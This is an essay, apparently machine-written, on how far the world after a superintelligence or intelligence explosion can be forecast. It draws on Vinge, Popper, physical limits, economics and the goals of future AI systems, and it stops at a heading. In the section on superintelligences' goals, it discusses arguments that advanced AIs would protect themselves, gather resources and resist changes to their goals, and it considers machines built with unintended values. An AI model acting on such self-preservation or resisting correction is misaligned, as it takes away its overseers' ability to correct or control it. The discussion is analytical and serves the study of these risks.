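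Nobody knows how uncontainable a superintelligence would be. One reason to expect many surprises is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, although people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. Another is that human psychology has many unexplored weaknesses that a clever persuader might exploit. But people know some domains very well. Chemists, for example, understand chemical reactions well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

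Because a very smart agent may use strategies unknown to us, it is riskier to forecast that it will fail than that it will get what it wants. An eleventh-century sceptic might have said that nobody would ever keep a house cool through a hot summer without cold water or ice. The sceptic would have been wrong, having assumed that he knew every method. Someone else might have said that rich people would one day live in cool houses, since they would pay well for the comfort and inventors would look for a way to provide it. That forecast would have been right even though the forecaster had no idea of the method.

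Neither of these forecasters could have foreseen the side effects. The engineers who introduced new cooling chemicals around 1930 made refrigerators safer, as they intended, but did not know that the chemicals would damage the ozone layer.

### What Yampolskiy's proof establishes

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the chess argument into a general proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

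The argument depends heavily on the word "accurately". Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions the system will take, even if they know its final goals. Someone who predicted 999 out of 1,000 decisions would still fall short of that standard. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance and may be able to predict the overall outcome. Two of his examples are Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a later game-playing program. Their developers did not know which moves the programs would choose, but they knew that the programs would try to win.

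The proof shows only that people would fail to predict some of a superintelligence's decisions, so it doesn't establish the unpredictability thesis, which is that they can know nothing about what comes after. Similarly, someone who can't predict every move of a chess game may still be able to predict who will win it.

One step in the proof is also doubtful outside games. People can often predict a decision from evidence that would not have helped them make it, such as announcements, purchases or a leaked plan. A typist who copies out a general's orders for a dawn attack can predict the attack without being good at strategy. The proof therefore works only for someone who has to predict the decision from the situation alone, as a chess player does.

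Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observer's beliefs change on seeing what the system does. He proposes, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. Chess doesn't fit this rule. If you think 20 legal moves are equally likely, learning which one the machine chose gives you log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of surprise, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss. The figure is the same whether the machine is slightly or vastly better than you. The result of the game becomes less surprising as the machine improves, and a win you thought 99% likely gives you less than 0.02 bits. Surprise can keep growing with intelligence only where there is no fixed list of options, so the rule is more plausible for strongly uncontainable agents than for the game-playing programs in his examples.

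He also relates his proof to known limits in computer science, such as Rice's theorem, which states that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a given way. But people can still prove things about particular programs. A programmer can prove that a sorting program always puts a list of names in alphabetical order, even if it takes millions of steps that nobody could list by hand. Yampolskiy himself cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that people can predict the large-scale behaviour of some processes even though they can't find a shortcut for working out the details.

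Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make a 100% safe AI impossible, but this does not follow from his proof. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's moves, but its programmers can make sure that it never plays an illegal one. Similarly, guaranteeing an AI's safety would only require excluding the dangerous actions, not predicting which of the others it would choose. Yampolskiy may still be right, because outside a game nobody can list all the dangerous actions. But then the obstacle is uncontainability, which his proof doesn't address.

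### Discoveries that nobody can announce in advance

Under the chess argument, people can still predict results as long as they know the rules. The second argument for the unpredictability thesis is about discoveries that change what people think the rules are, as the science behind air conditioning did. A superintelligence would probably make such discoveries.

The philosopher Karl Popper stated it in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant the belief that history follows laws towards a definite end, and Marxism was one of his main targets. His reasoning has three steps:

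1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper supported that step by arguing that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. For example, if a physicist worked out on Monday what she was going to discover on Friday, she would have discovered it on Monday.

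Popper's argument also applies to superintelligences, because his predictor can be a machine. A superintelligence could not know in March what it would first find out in April. This complicates the strong event-horizon claim that only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman mind could know what it will do. If Popper is right, being as smart isn't enough, and part of the future after superintelligence is unpredictable to everyone, including the superintelligence.

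But the argument applies only to a predictor's own results. A chemistry teacher knows on Monday what her pupils will find out on Friday. In the same way, a superintelligence might know what human scientists were about to discover, but people would have no such advantage over a superintelligence.

Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, gave an example in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody else will invent the wheel because he has just done so. Predicting the wheel requires explaining what it is, and the first person to explain that has invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept. His argument still allows for predicting improvements to familiar things, such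 as a longer bridge or a faster horse.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Future discoveries don't make the future as a whole unpredictable, or it would have been unpredictable in every decade of modern science. By Popper's argument, nobody in 1950 could have announced the structure of DNA, which biologists found by 1960. But people in 1950 still made many good forecasts for 1960. For instance, they could predict roughly how many 20-year-olds there would be, because all of them had already been born.

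Popper did not deny this. He distinguished a conditional prediction ("if X happens, Y will follow") from an unconditional prophecy ("Y will happen"), and thought that scientific predictions are mostly conditional. He also accepted that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it. Read this way, the argument is sound but gives no reason to treat superintelligence as a special case.

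Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* finds a deeper fault in Popper's argument. Popper calls something "future knowledge" only if nobody has it now, so by definition nobody has future knowledge now. This doesn't show that any such knowledge will ever exist. Similarly, a teacher might tell a class that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. The teacher's reason is true by definition, but it doesn't prove that the exam contains a question the class can't answer.

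This criticism is correct, but it weakens Popper's argument only slightly. Every recent decade has brought unexpected discoveries, and *Popper and the Course of History* accepts that more are very likely. The argument then rests on experience as well as logic, which makes it weaker than Popper hoped, but it is still a good reason to expect surprises.

More importantly, people can know a lot about a discovery without having made it. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted that television would show distant events as they happened, although they had no idea how to build a set. MacIntyre's Stone Age prophet could likewise have predicted, correctly and without inventing the wheel, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them.

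Sometimes people can predict much more than the purpose. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used the gaps in his table of the elements to describe several undiscovered elements, including a metal about six times as dense as water. Chemists found this metal, gallium, in 1875, and it is 5.9 times as dense as water. A defender of Popper could answer that Mendeleev had already discovered whatever he predicted correctly, and that only the rest was future knowledge. But then the argument puts no limit on how much people can foresee, because anything they foresee would no longer count as future knowledge.

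Mises Wire adds that somebody who can't know all the important developments ahead may still know one of them, for example that capitalism is doomed. But a discovery that nobody expects might save capitalism, so a forecaster would have to show that no likely discovery could overturn the forecast. Forecasts about societies rarely pass this test as easily as forecasts of eclipses do. Popper thought eclipses could be predicted because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Astronomers expect a total eclipse of the Sun on 30 April 2060, and no new theory in biology or economics will change the date.

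Popper also distinguished laws, which hold whenever their conditions are met, from trends, which describe what has happened so far and can stop when the conditions behind them change. World population growth sped up for centuries, but the growth rate peaked in the late 1960s and has fallen since. Anyone who extends a trend in AI progress past superintelligence has to explain why it would continue, because superintelligence would change the conditions that produced it.

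### Twenty years of progress in two

Popper's argument applies to every decade, but it undermines forecasts more in a decade with more discoveries. It is therefore especially relevant to the singularity only because discoveries would come faster.

Suppose again that people can foresee 20 years of progress at today's pace. The prediction horizon is then the date by which that much progress has happened. If s(t) is the pace of progress at time t, measured as a multiple of today's pace, the horizon T satisfies

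∫ s(t) dt = 20, taken from now to T

This covers speed-ups that start later or build up gradually, as well as the sudden one that leaves only two years:

| Pace of progress | Distance of the horizon |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 20 years |
| Becomes ten times faster in five years' time | 6.5 years |
| Doubles every year from now on | 3.9 years |
| Becomes ten times faster now | 2 years |

In the second case, the first five years use up five years of foresight, and the remaining fifteen years of foresight last only a year and a half. A forecaster at the end of 2026 who thought they could see to 2046 could really see only to the middle of 2033. If the pace doubles every year, the horizon also keeps moving closer, and after 3.9 years it is just over eleven months away.

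The calculation is based on people being able to foresee a fixed amount of progress, which is only roughly right. Eclipses don't depend on progress, so faster progress would not shorten how far ahead we can predict them. Forecasts of how many 20-year-olds there will be depend mainly on births, and faster progress would not shorten pregnancies. Better tools could also extend foresight. If AI advisers doubled the amount of progress that people could foresee, a tenfold speed-up would leave a horizon of four years instead of two. But Popper's argument applies to those advisers too, since they could not foresee their own later discoveries.

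In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think advanced AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum.

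Faster technological progress would make forecasting harder because human thinking and learning are hard to speed up. If they sped up along with everything else, the same history would happen faster and nobody's foresight would suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century in which technology develops as it really did but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to notice what had changed, so their forecasts would rest on older information and have to cover more progress.

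The speed-up would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster progress in subjects that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments are expensive or take a long time, such as particle physics and drug development. A forecaster might then be unable to predict mathematics more than a few months ahead but still have a fair idea of which particle accelerators would exist in ten years.

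MacAskill and Moorhouse also hold that conceptual advances are harder to predict than new technologies. MacIntyre's example of the wheel helps to explain why. People can describe a technology by what it does, as they did with television, without saying how it would work. Describing a new concept without already having it is much harder.

The real history of the years after 1925 contains an example. The mathematician David Hilbert hoped to show that a single set of axioms could settle every question in mathematics. On 8 September 1930 he told an audience in Königsberg that in mathematics there was nothing people could not know. The day before, in the same city, the young logician Kurt Gödel had announced that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Hilbert, the leading expert, was missing more than details, because the result he was working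 towards turned out to be impossible.

New concepts can also change what people value. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of developments from the past century includes second-wave feminism, animal rights and new theories of justice. Someone in 1925 who correctly foresaw the aeroplanes and computers of 2025 might still have been wrong about what would shock people. If a century of change happened in a decade, moral and political forecasts could therefore fail well before forecasts about machines.

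### A wall or a fog

Vinge's "opaque wall" implies that our ignorance of what follows the singularity differs in kind from ordinary ignorance about the future, because the singularity would bring a better kind of mind and not just faster progress.

Some of Vinge's evidence fits a gradual change better. He recalled in 1993 that when he began to write, it was easy to come up with ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months, although he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. This looks like a moving horizon, and the lead time shrank before any superhuman intelligence existed.

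Hanson thought the difference was only one of degree. He saw no sharp horizon blocking all view beyond it, and wrote that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He accepted that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to foresee. But he complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point, and he begged Vinge to take it back.

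In his 1998 reply, Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that humans could understand higher levels of thought at least in general terms. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. Hanson then wrote, in a message headed *Singularity*, that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked to use the word for some reason. Hanson found it hard to object to the milder phrase "qualitatively less understandable". Nine days later, in another message with the same heading, he gave up on the focused debate he had planned, because he had wrongly assumed that Vinge had a specific enough concept to support one.

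The physicist Michael Nielsen, who also commented on Vinge's idea that year, pointed out that a prediction need not be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. On this view, a future is completely unpredictable only if people have no reason to think any one outcome more likely than another. Neither the argument from smarter agents nor the argument from future knowledge shows that the answer to every question about the world after superintelligence would be completely unpredictable in this sense.

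Foresight that fades gradually can still seem to end abruptly if progress is fast enough. Suppose the advantage of a forecast over a guess halves with every ten years of progress at today's pace. After a century of such progress, in 2126, only about a thousandth of that advantage would be left. If AI packs that century of progress into the next ten years, forecasts for 2036 are as poor as forecasts for 2126 would otherwise have been. Foresight would then almost vanish within a decade, even though it faded at the same rate per discovery throughout.

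New concepts are the best reason to think that Vinge was right about a difference in kind. Forecasters can't give odds on an outcome they can't describe, but they can give a probability to "something nobody has thought of". A forecaster in 1925 might have given it 30% for the most important invention of the next century. A forecaster who expects strongly uncontainable minds should give it much more. Vinge's wall would be the case in which it gets 100% on every question anyone can ask. It may come close to that for the question of which ideas a superintelligence will find most interesting, but its probability is still very small for the question of whether the computers will need electricity.

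## What a forecast past an intelligence explosion can rest on

A statement about the future counts as a forecast only if it makes some futures less likely than others. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) write in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that someone who believes a prediction should expect to see different things from someone who rejects it. The claim that fewer than a billion people will be alive in 2100 is a forecast by this standard, whether or not anyone has a good reason to believe it. "After superintelligence, nothing will ever be the same" is too vague to be one, because it fits a paradise, a desert and nearly everything in between.

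A forecast doesn't need a date. Armstrong and colleagues count conditional statements as forecasts, such as Hanson's claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. They also count impossibility results. For example, the law of conservation of energy lets us predict that every perpetual-motion machine will fail, including those not yet invented.

Some statements sound impressive but rule out almost nothing. Bruce Edmonds, for example, argued from mathematical results that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that an algorithm could still outperform every human in every situation any human will ever meet, so Edmonds's argument does not rule out AI, though it seems to at first.

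Nielsen counts the future as predictable if people have reason to give the possible outcomes unequal probabilities. Applying this test requires a list of outcomes. Someone with no idea what will happen might give a probability of one third each to people staying in charge, people living under machine rule, and people dying out. If they then split machine rule into a happy and an unhappy version and gave all four outcomes a quarter, their probability of extinction would fall from a third to a quarter, although they had learned nothing. Anyone who calls the future unpredictable therefore has to specify which outcomes they are comparing.

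Forecasts that exclude very little, such as "computers will still need energy," are safe and easy to make. More informative forecasts about what follows an intelligence explosion need better support, which can come from physical law, mathematical proof, economics, or the goals of the new minds.

### Physical law

No signal or object can travel faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and greater intelligence would not change that. If a superintelligence appeared on Earth on 1 January 2040, it could not affect the nearest star beyond the Sun before the spring of 2044. If a mind were spread over Earth and Mars, each half would wait at least six minutes for a reply from the other. If it thought a million times faster than a human, those six minutes would feel like more than eleven years, so the halves would probably act as separate minds.

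Thermodynamics also limits computing. A computer that erases one bit of information must give off at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit is a useful check on Kurzweil's figure of 10⁶⁰ calculations a second for the civilisation of 2099. If each calculation erased one bit at room temperature, the computers would need as much power as 7.5 trillion suns give off. A civilisation that left Earth in 2040 at the speed of light would have reached only a few thousand stars by 2099. Kurzweil's figure is therefore possible only if the computers hardly ever erase anything, or run on something far richer than starlight. No known law forbids computers that hardly ever erase, since a machine that keeps enough information to run every step backwards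 doesn't have to.

Physical limits can also show that a trend must end, though not when. If the world's computers used 100 gigawatts and their consumption doubled every year, after 21 years they would need more power than the Earth receives from the Sun.

Physicists may still find new laws, but they can also find new limits in the laws they already have. Nielsen's example was the 1982 proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The two groups who proved it used only elementary facts physicists had known since the 1920s.

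*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, concludes that superintelligence will not be omnipotent. According to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, the limits they list include the speed of light, the heat from erasing bits, and the time it takes to move matter around. They add that nobody can be certain a superintelligence would cure ageing, upload human brains or enclose a star in solar collectors. But none of these feats breaks a known law of physics, so this caveat doesn't rule them out. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* takes the passage as a sign that the researchers may think superintelligence quite capable of such things.

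Bostrom's boldest forecast in 1998 was that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that spread as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, it would reach the far side of the Milky Way in about 150,000 years. A sphere that expands at speed v has a volume of (4/3)π(vt)³ after t years, so its volume doubles every time t grows by 26%. After 1,000 years the next doubling takes 260 years, and after 10,000 years it takes 2,600. A civilisation that needs matter and energy to grow therefore can't keep doubling every year, however intelligent it is.

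The colonisation forecast also assumes that the superintelligence will want more matter and energy than it has at home. Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski question this in *The Eternal Complement*, an October 2026 essay printed in Chinese in Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI员工长文*. They suggest that a civilisation might discover the deepest truths on one planet by reasoning well, and so have no need to spread. This would also explain why astronomers have seen no sign of other civilisations. Bostrom used his forecast to argue against a different explanation, Vinge's suggestion that alien civilisations are too weird to interact with. If Bostrom is right that superintelligences colonise space, the absence of any sign suggests that few or none have arisen near enough for us to notice.

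Adding a date makes the forecast much riskier. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reports Demis Hassabis's claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level, will let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030". The speed of light allows a start in 2030, but it limits the colonists to less than ten light-years from Earth by 2040.

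### Proved limits and conjectured ones

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The product of two matrices with n rows and n columns has n² entries, and the schoolbook method needs n multiplications for each entry, or n³ in all. For centuries people thought this was the fastest way. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that a two-by-two product needs eight multiplications, and found a way to do it with seven. Applied repeatedly to larger grids, his method multiplies the work by seven instead of eight every time n doubles, so the exponent of n falls from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

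Over the following decades, researchers brought the exponent down to just above 2.37, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. Many expected it to reach 2, which would make multiplying two matrices almost as fast as writing down their entries. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4. Shpilka (2026) soon explained the method and gave an explicit version in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better, which Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI's paper comes with a formalisation of the exponent in Lean, the proof-checking program.

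| Method | Exponent | Operations for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 10¹⁸ |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Best before October 2026 | 2.37 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| What many had hoped for | 2 | 10¹² |

For matrices with a million rows and columns, n^2.25 is about 32,000 times smaller than n³. But the exponent only describes how the work grows, and the table leaves out the constant that multiplies each figure. If the fast method's constant were 100,000 times larger than the schoolbook method's, the schoolbook method would still be quicker at this size.

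Because of the proof, no future discovery can overturn the forecast that in the year 3000 no mind will have a general method of multiplying matrices with an exponent of 2.2. This holds even for a superintelligence, provided the method works by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing numbers. A superintelligence could still settle for an approximate answer, take advantage of a matrix that is mostly zeros, or find a way to do without the product.

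The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses also looked like limits, but nobody had proved them. The 3SUM problem is to find whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Checking every pair against the rest of the list takes about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could have an exponent below 2. The shortest-paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The standard method takes about n³ steps, and researchers assumed that no exponent below 3 was possible. They used both assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

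"Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP..." (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) credits an internal Anthropic model with the proof, which she and Alman simplified and strengthened.

Leaving constants aside again, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1% of the work on a list of a million numbers. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the saving to reach half, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. These results remove the argument someone could have made in 2025 that superintelligences would need about 10¹² steps for a list of a million numbers, but they don't make that forecast false.

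The usual evidence for a conjectured limit is that many clever people have tried and failed to beat it. This is good evidence about what people will manage next year, but much weaker evidence about minds that are far better at the same work. A proof doesn't have this weakness. Genewein and colleagues also list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another widely used assumption about hard problems, among recent work by AI systems. Experts made the opposite mistake with matrix multiplication, where they expected a faster method than any mind can find.

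Even a proved limit on computation may matter less than it seems. Nielsen's 1998 example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out what a huge circuit does from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no computer, not even a quantum one, can solve it efficiently in general. But such proofs are usually about the hardest cases, which a superintelligence may seldom face. Finding the best way to fold a protein is NP-hard in simplified models, yet the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well.

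### Scarcity and competition

Much of economics depends only on agents wanting more than they can have, so it might apply to machines as well as to people. Bostrom thought that if several independent agents competed after the singularity, economic rationality would make parts of their behaviour predictable.

Wages are a simple case. Suppose a program can do a job for two dollars an hour in running costs, and copying it costs almost nothing. As long as employers pay more than two dollars, the program's owner can profit by running another copy. Competition then lowers the pay to about two dollars, and a person who does the job no better has to accept that or find other work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, an hour of the program's work would cost about a twentieth of a cent after six years.

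Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the fullest attempt to forecast a world of machine minds in this way. Hanson assumes that engineers will learn to scan a human brain and run it as software before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. He calls these emulations "ems" and applies standard economics and social science to them. In his forecast, their wages fall close to the cost of running them. Most are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. They crowd into a few dense cities, because fast minds find long-distance signals slow. Biological humans lose their jobs and live on their investments. The economy doubles every month or so, and after a year or two something else may replace the em society.

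The forecast of rapid doubling is based partly on a pattern Hanson saw in history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and another 67 times faster with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

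Armstrong and colleagues tested this pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Climate or geography might have confined early humans to a few places, which would have delayed farming. Industry might have begun with the ancient Greeks, or much later than it did if Europe had lacked coal. If the dates could so easily have been different, it is hard to see why the date and speed of the next change should be predictable from them.

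Other critics attacked Hanson's picture of em society. His colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, argued that owners would select ems for docility, so the result would look more like slavery than a labour market. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that Hanson's world was too much like ours, given how much people could do to a mind once it was software. Both objected to the assumption that ems would live and work much as people do. Hanson answers in the book that brains are so tangled that engineers could make only small useful changes at first.

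A larger problem is that Hanson's forecast assumes brain emulations, or ems, will arrive before other human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. By late 2026, AI systems trained on human writing were proving famous theorems, while nobody had emulated a human brain. The argument about wages still holds, because it requires only cheap copies that do the job as well as people. But Hanson's forecasts about how ems would sleep, make friends and fall in love do not apply to minds without human brains.

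Competition also supports forecasts about which agents will become common. Suppose two kinds of software agent start in equal numbers, and one kind grows by 11% a month and the other by 10%. After about 42 years, the slower kind makes up 1% of the total. This happens whatever the agents' goals are, so a forecaster can expect a competitive world to fill up with agents that multiply quickly, even without knowing what else they do.

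Economics can also suggest what would still be scarce if ideas became plentiful. Asirvatham and Mokski argue that ideas and the ability to carry them out are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. Galileo needed two lenses and a tube, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost 10 billion dollars and involved more than 300 organisations. They forecast that if AI produces ideas faster than people can test them, laboratories, factories and energy will limit progress. How much they limit it depends on how often reasoning can replace an experiment, which nobody knows. Max More made a similar argument in his 1998 comment on Vinge, predicting "a Surge, not a Singularity" because he expected a superintelligence to need money and other people's cooperation.

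All these forecasts fail if a single agent, or a group acting as one, can prevent the competition. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent agents. Yudkowsky went further in his own comment that year and asked whether goals would still conflict or resources still be limited. Resources would probably stay limited, because nothing travels faster than light and computing takes energy, but physical law does not determine how many agents there would be. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect AGI to arrive through societies of agents, in which case economists would at least have interactions between agents to analyse.

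### The goals of the first superintelligences

If one agent does get its way, its goals matter more than the market. Vingean uncertainty already lets people expect a capable agent to succeed without knowing how, so knowing what it wanted would tell them a good deal about the future. In 1998 Bostrom turned this into what he called the track hypothesis:

1. People will build the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence their values.
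2. A superintelligence will have the technology to make the world conform to its values.
3. It will not change its most fundamental values.
4. The world will therefore settle into the state that contains as much as possible of whatever those values favour.

Bostrom called such a state an attractor. Each plausible set of values has its own attractor, and the course of events leading to it is a track. A forecaster would identify the possible futures by listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence is built. Bostrom thought the list might be fairly short. A superintelligence could equally have the goal of turning the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one with that goal.

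Bostrom's example of a future with as much pleasure as possible shows that a forecaster could know which values would guide the future and still know little about the outcome. Values may also not determine a single best state. Someone who cares about both freedom and safety has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and a small difference in that decision could lead to a very different world.

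The builders may also fail to give the machine the values they intended. Bostrom allowed for this but treated it as the result of a serious mistake. If such mistakes are likely, a list of human values is a poor guide to the future, and the park benches must again be counted among the possible outcomes.

Some forecasts might still hold after an intelligence explosion. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AIs with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals, because doing so helps with almost any goal. His argument would support Bostrom's forecast of an expanding sphere even if no one knew the purpose of the expansion. Armstrong and colleagues judged the argument much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

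If several superintelligences with different values appear at about the same time, the outcome may be a bargain or a long struggle that none of them would have chosen, and the values of the first one might have little effect on it. A forecaster would then need to know how strong each one was as well as what it valued.

The argument for stable values is that an agent judges every plan by its present goals. An agent that wants park benches would expect fewer of them if it came to want fountains instead, so it has a reason to prevent that change. But this assumes that the agent has definite goals and can foresee how a redesign will affect them. If each redesign has a 99.9% chance of preserving the goals, the chance that they survive 1,000 redesigns is only about 37%. But if the first redesign has a 1% risk of changing the goals, and each redesign halves the risk in the next one, the agent has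 about a 98% chance of keeping its goals forever. A forecast that the goals will last therefore depends on whether agents get better at preserving them quickly enough as they become smarter.

In 1998 Yudkowsky expected goals to change for a different reason. He thought minds much smarter than ours would be better at working out what is truly good, and would pursue it. If so, they would all end up with the same goals, and their builders' values would hardly matter. Bostrom thought it a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and adopt a worthy goal, because a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. Yudkowsky later abandoned his 1998 view.

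### A subject for research

Researchers have recently begun to study the period after human-level AI more systematically. One attempt was a July 2025 workshop on what society might settle into after AGI. One of its organisers, David Duvenaud, wants to ground speculation in evidence, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. In September 2026 Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes as a forum for their own and outside researchers.

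One of the institute's essays, Genewein's *What comes after AGI?* (19 November 2026), presents the period beyond AGI as a subject moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research and questions of governance. Genewein describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models with more data, new kinds of AI, better coordination among many agents, and AI that improves AI.

*From AGI to ASI* discusses the same routes at greater length. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent only if it outdid, in nearly every field, what tens of thousands of experts could achieve by working together for ten years. To estimate how fast AI might approach this level, they multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they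 round down to ten. If tenfold yearly growth continued for a decade, the effective computing power available to AI would grow by a factor of 10 billion.

The result is very sensitive to its inputs. If investment stopped growing, the yearly growth factor would be 4.5 and the ten-year factor about 3.4 million, roughly 3,000 times smaller. Genewein and colleagues warn that the margins of uncertainty explode under such growth, so a median forecast may not be much help in making decisions.

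Researchers could also study possible obstacles now. Alexander Lerchner, for example, suggests that current AI may be good at recombining human concepts but unable to form new ones. A model trained only on what people knew before Newton might never arrive at general relativity, however much data it had. If this is right, superintelligence may have to wait for experiments in the physical world. Researchers could test the idea on a small scale by training a model on texts from before some discovery and checking whether it makes that discovery.

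Such a test would provide evidence about how AI might become superintelligent, but much less about the world afterwards, because researchers can't experiment on a society that doesn't exist yet.

### From grounds to probabilities

People mostly want to know whether humans will survive, who will be in charge and what their own lives will be like. Physical law and mathematical proof are the most secure grounds for a forecast, but they don't answer any of these questions. Economics helps more. It suggests that people who lost their wages could still live well if they owned enough of the machines, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone would respect their ownership. The answers therefore depend heavily on the goals of the new minds, which are the least secure ground for a forecast.

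A forecaster can still combine the grounds. Suppose someone considers three cases: a superintelligence with the values its builders intended, several rivals with different values, and a single superintelligence with unintended ones. They judge that the chance of humans surviving for a century would be 95% in the first case, 50% with rivals and 5% with unintended values. If they give the three cases probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the overall chance of survival is

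0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.635

or 63.5%. Someone else might accept every conditional judgement but think unintended values much likelier, and give the cases 20%, 30% and 50%. Their answer would be 36.5%. All these numbers are illustrations, but they show how two people can agree about physics, mathematics and economics and still disagree about survival.

Similarly, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the two sides of the debate over whether AGI would transform society differ less about the technology itself than about how technological change has worked in the past and will work in future. Their disagreement is partly about history, where there is a record to examine. There is no such record for the goals of superintelligences, so the 50% and 20% in the example have to come largely from judgement.

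## Forecasts that have been made and how far they agree

Economists and AI researchers have published many forecasts about very capable AI. Their estimates of its effect on economic growth can differ by a factor of ten, partly because they assume different futures. Few of the forecasts cover the world after an intelligence explosion in much detail.

### What 560 people expect of the American economy

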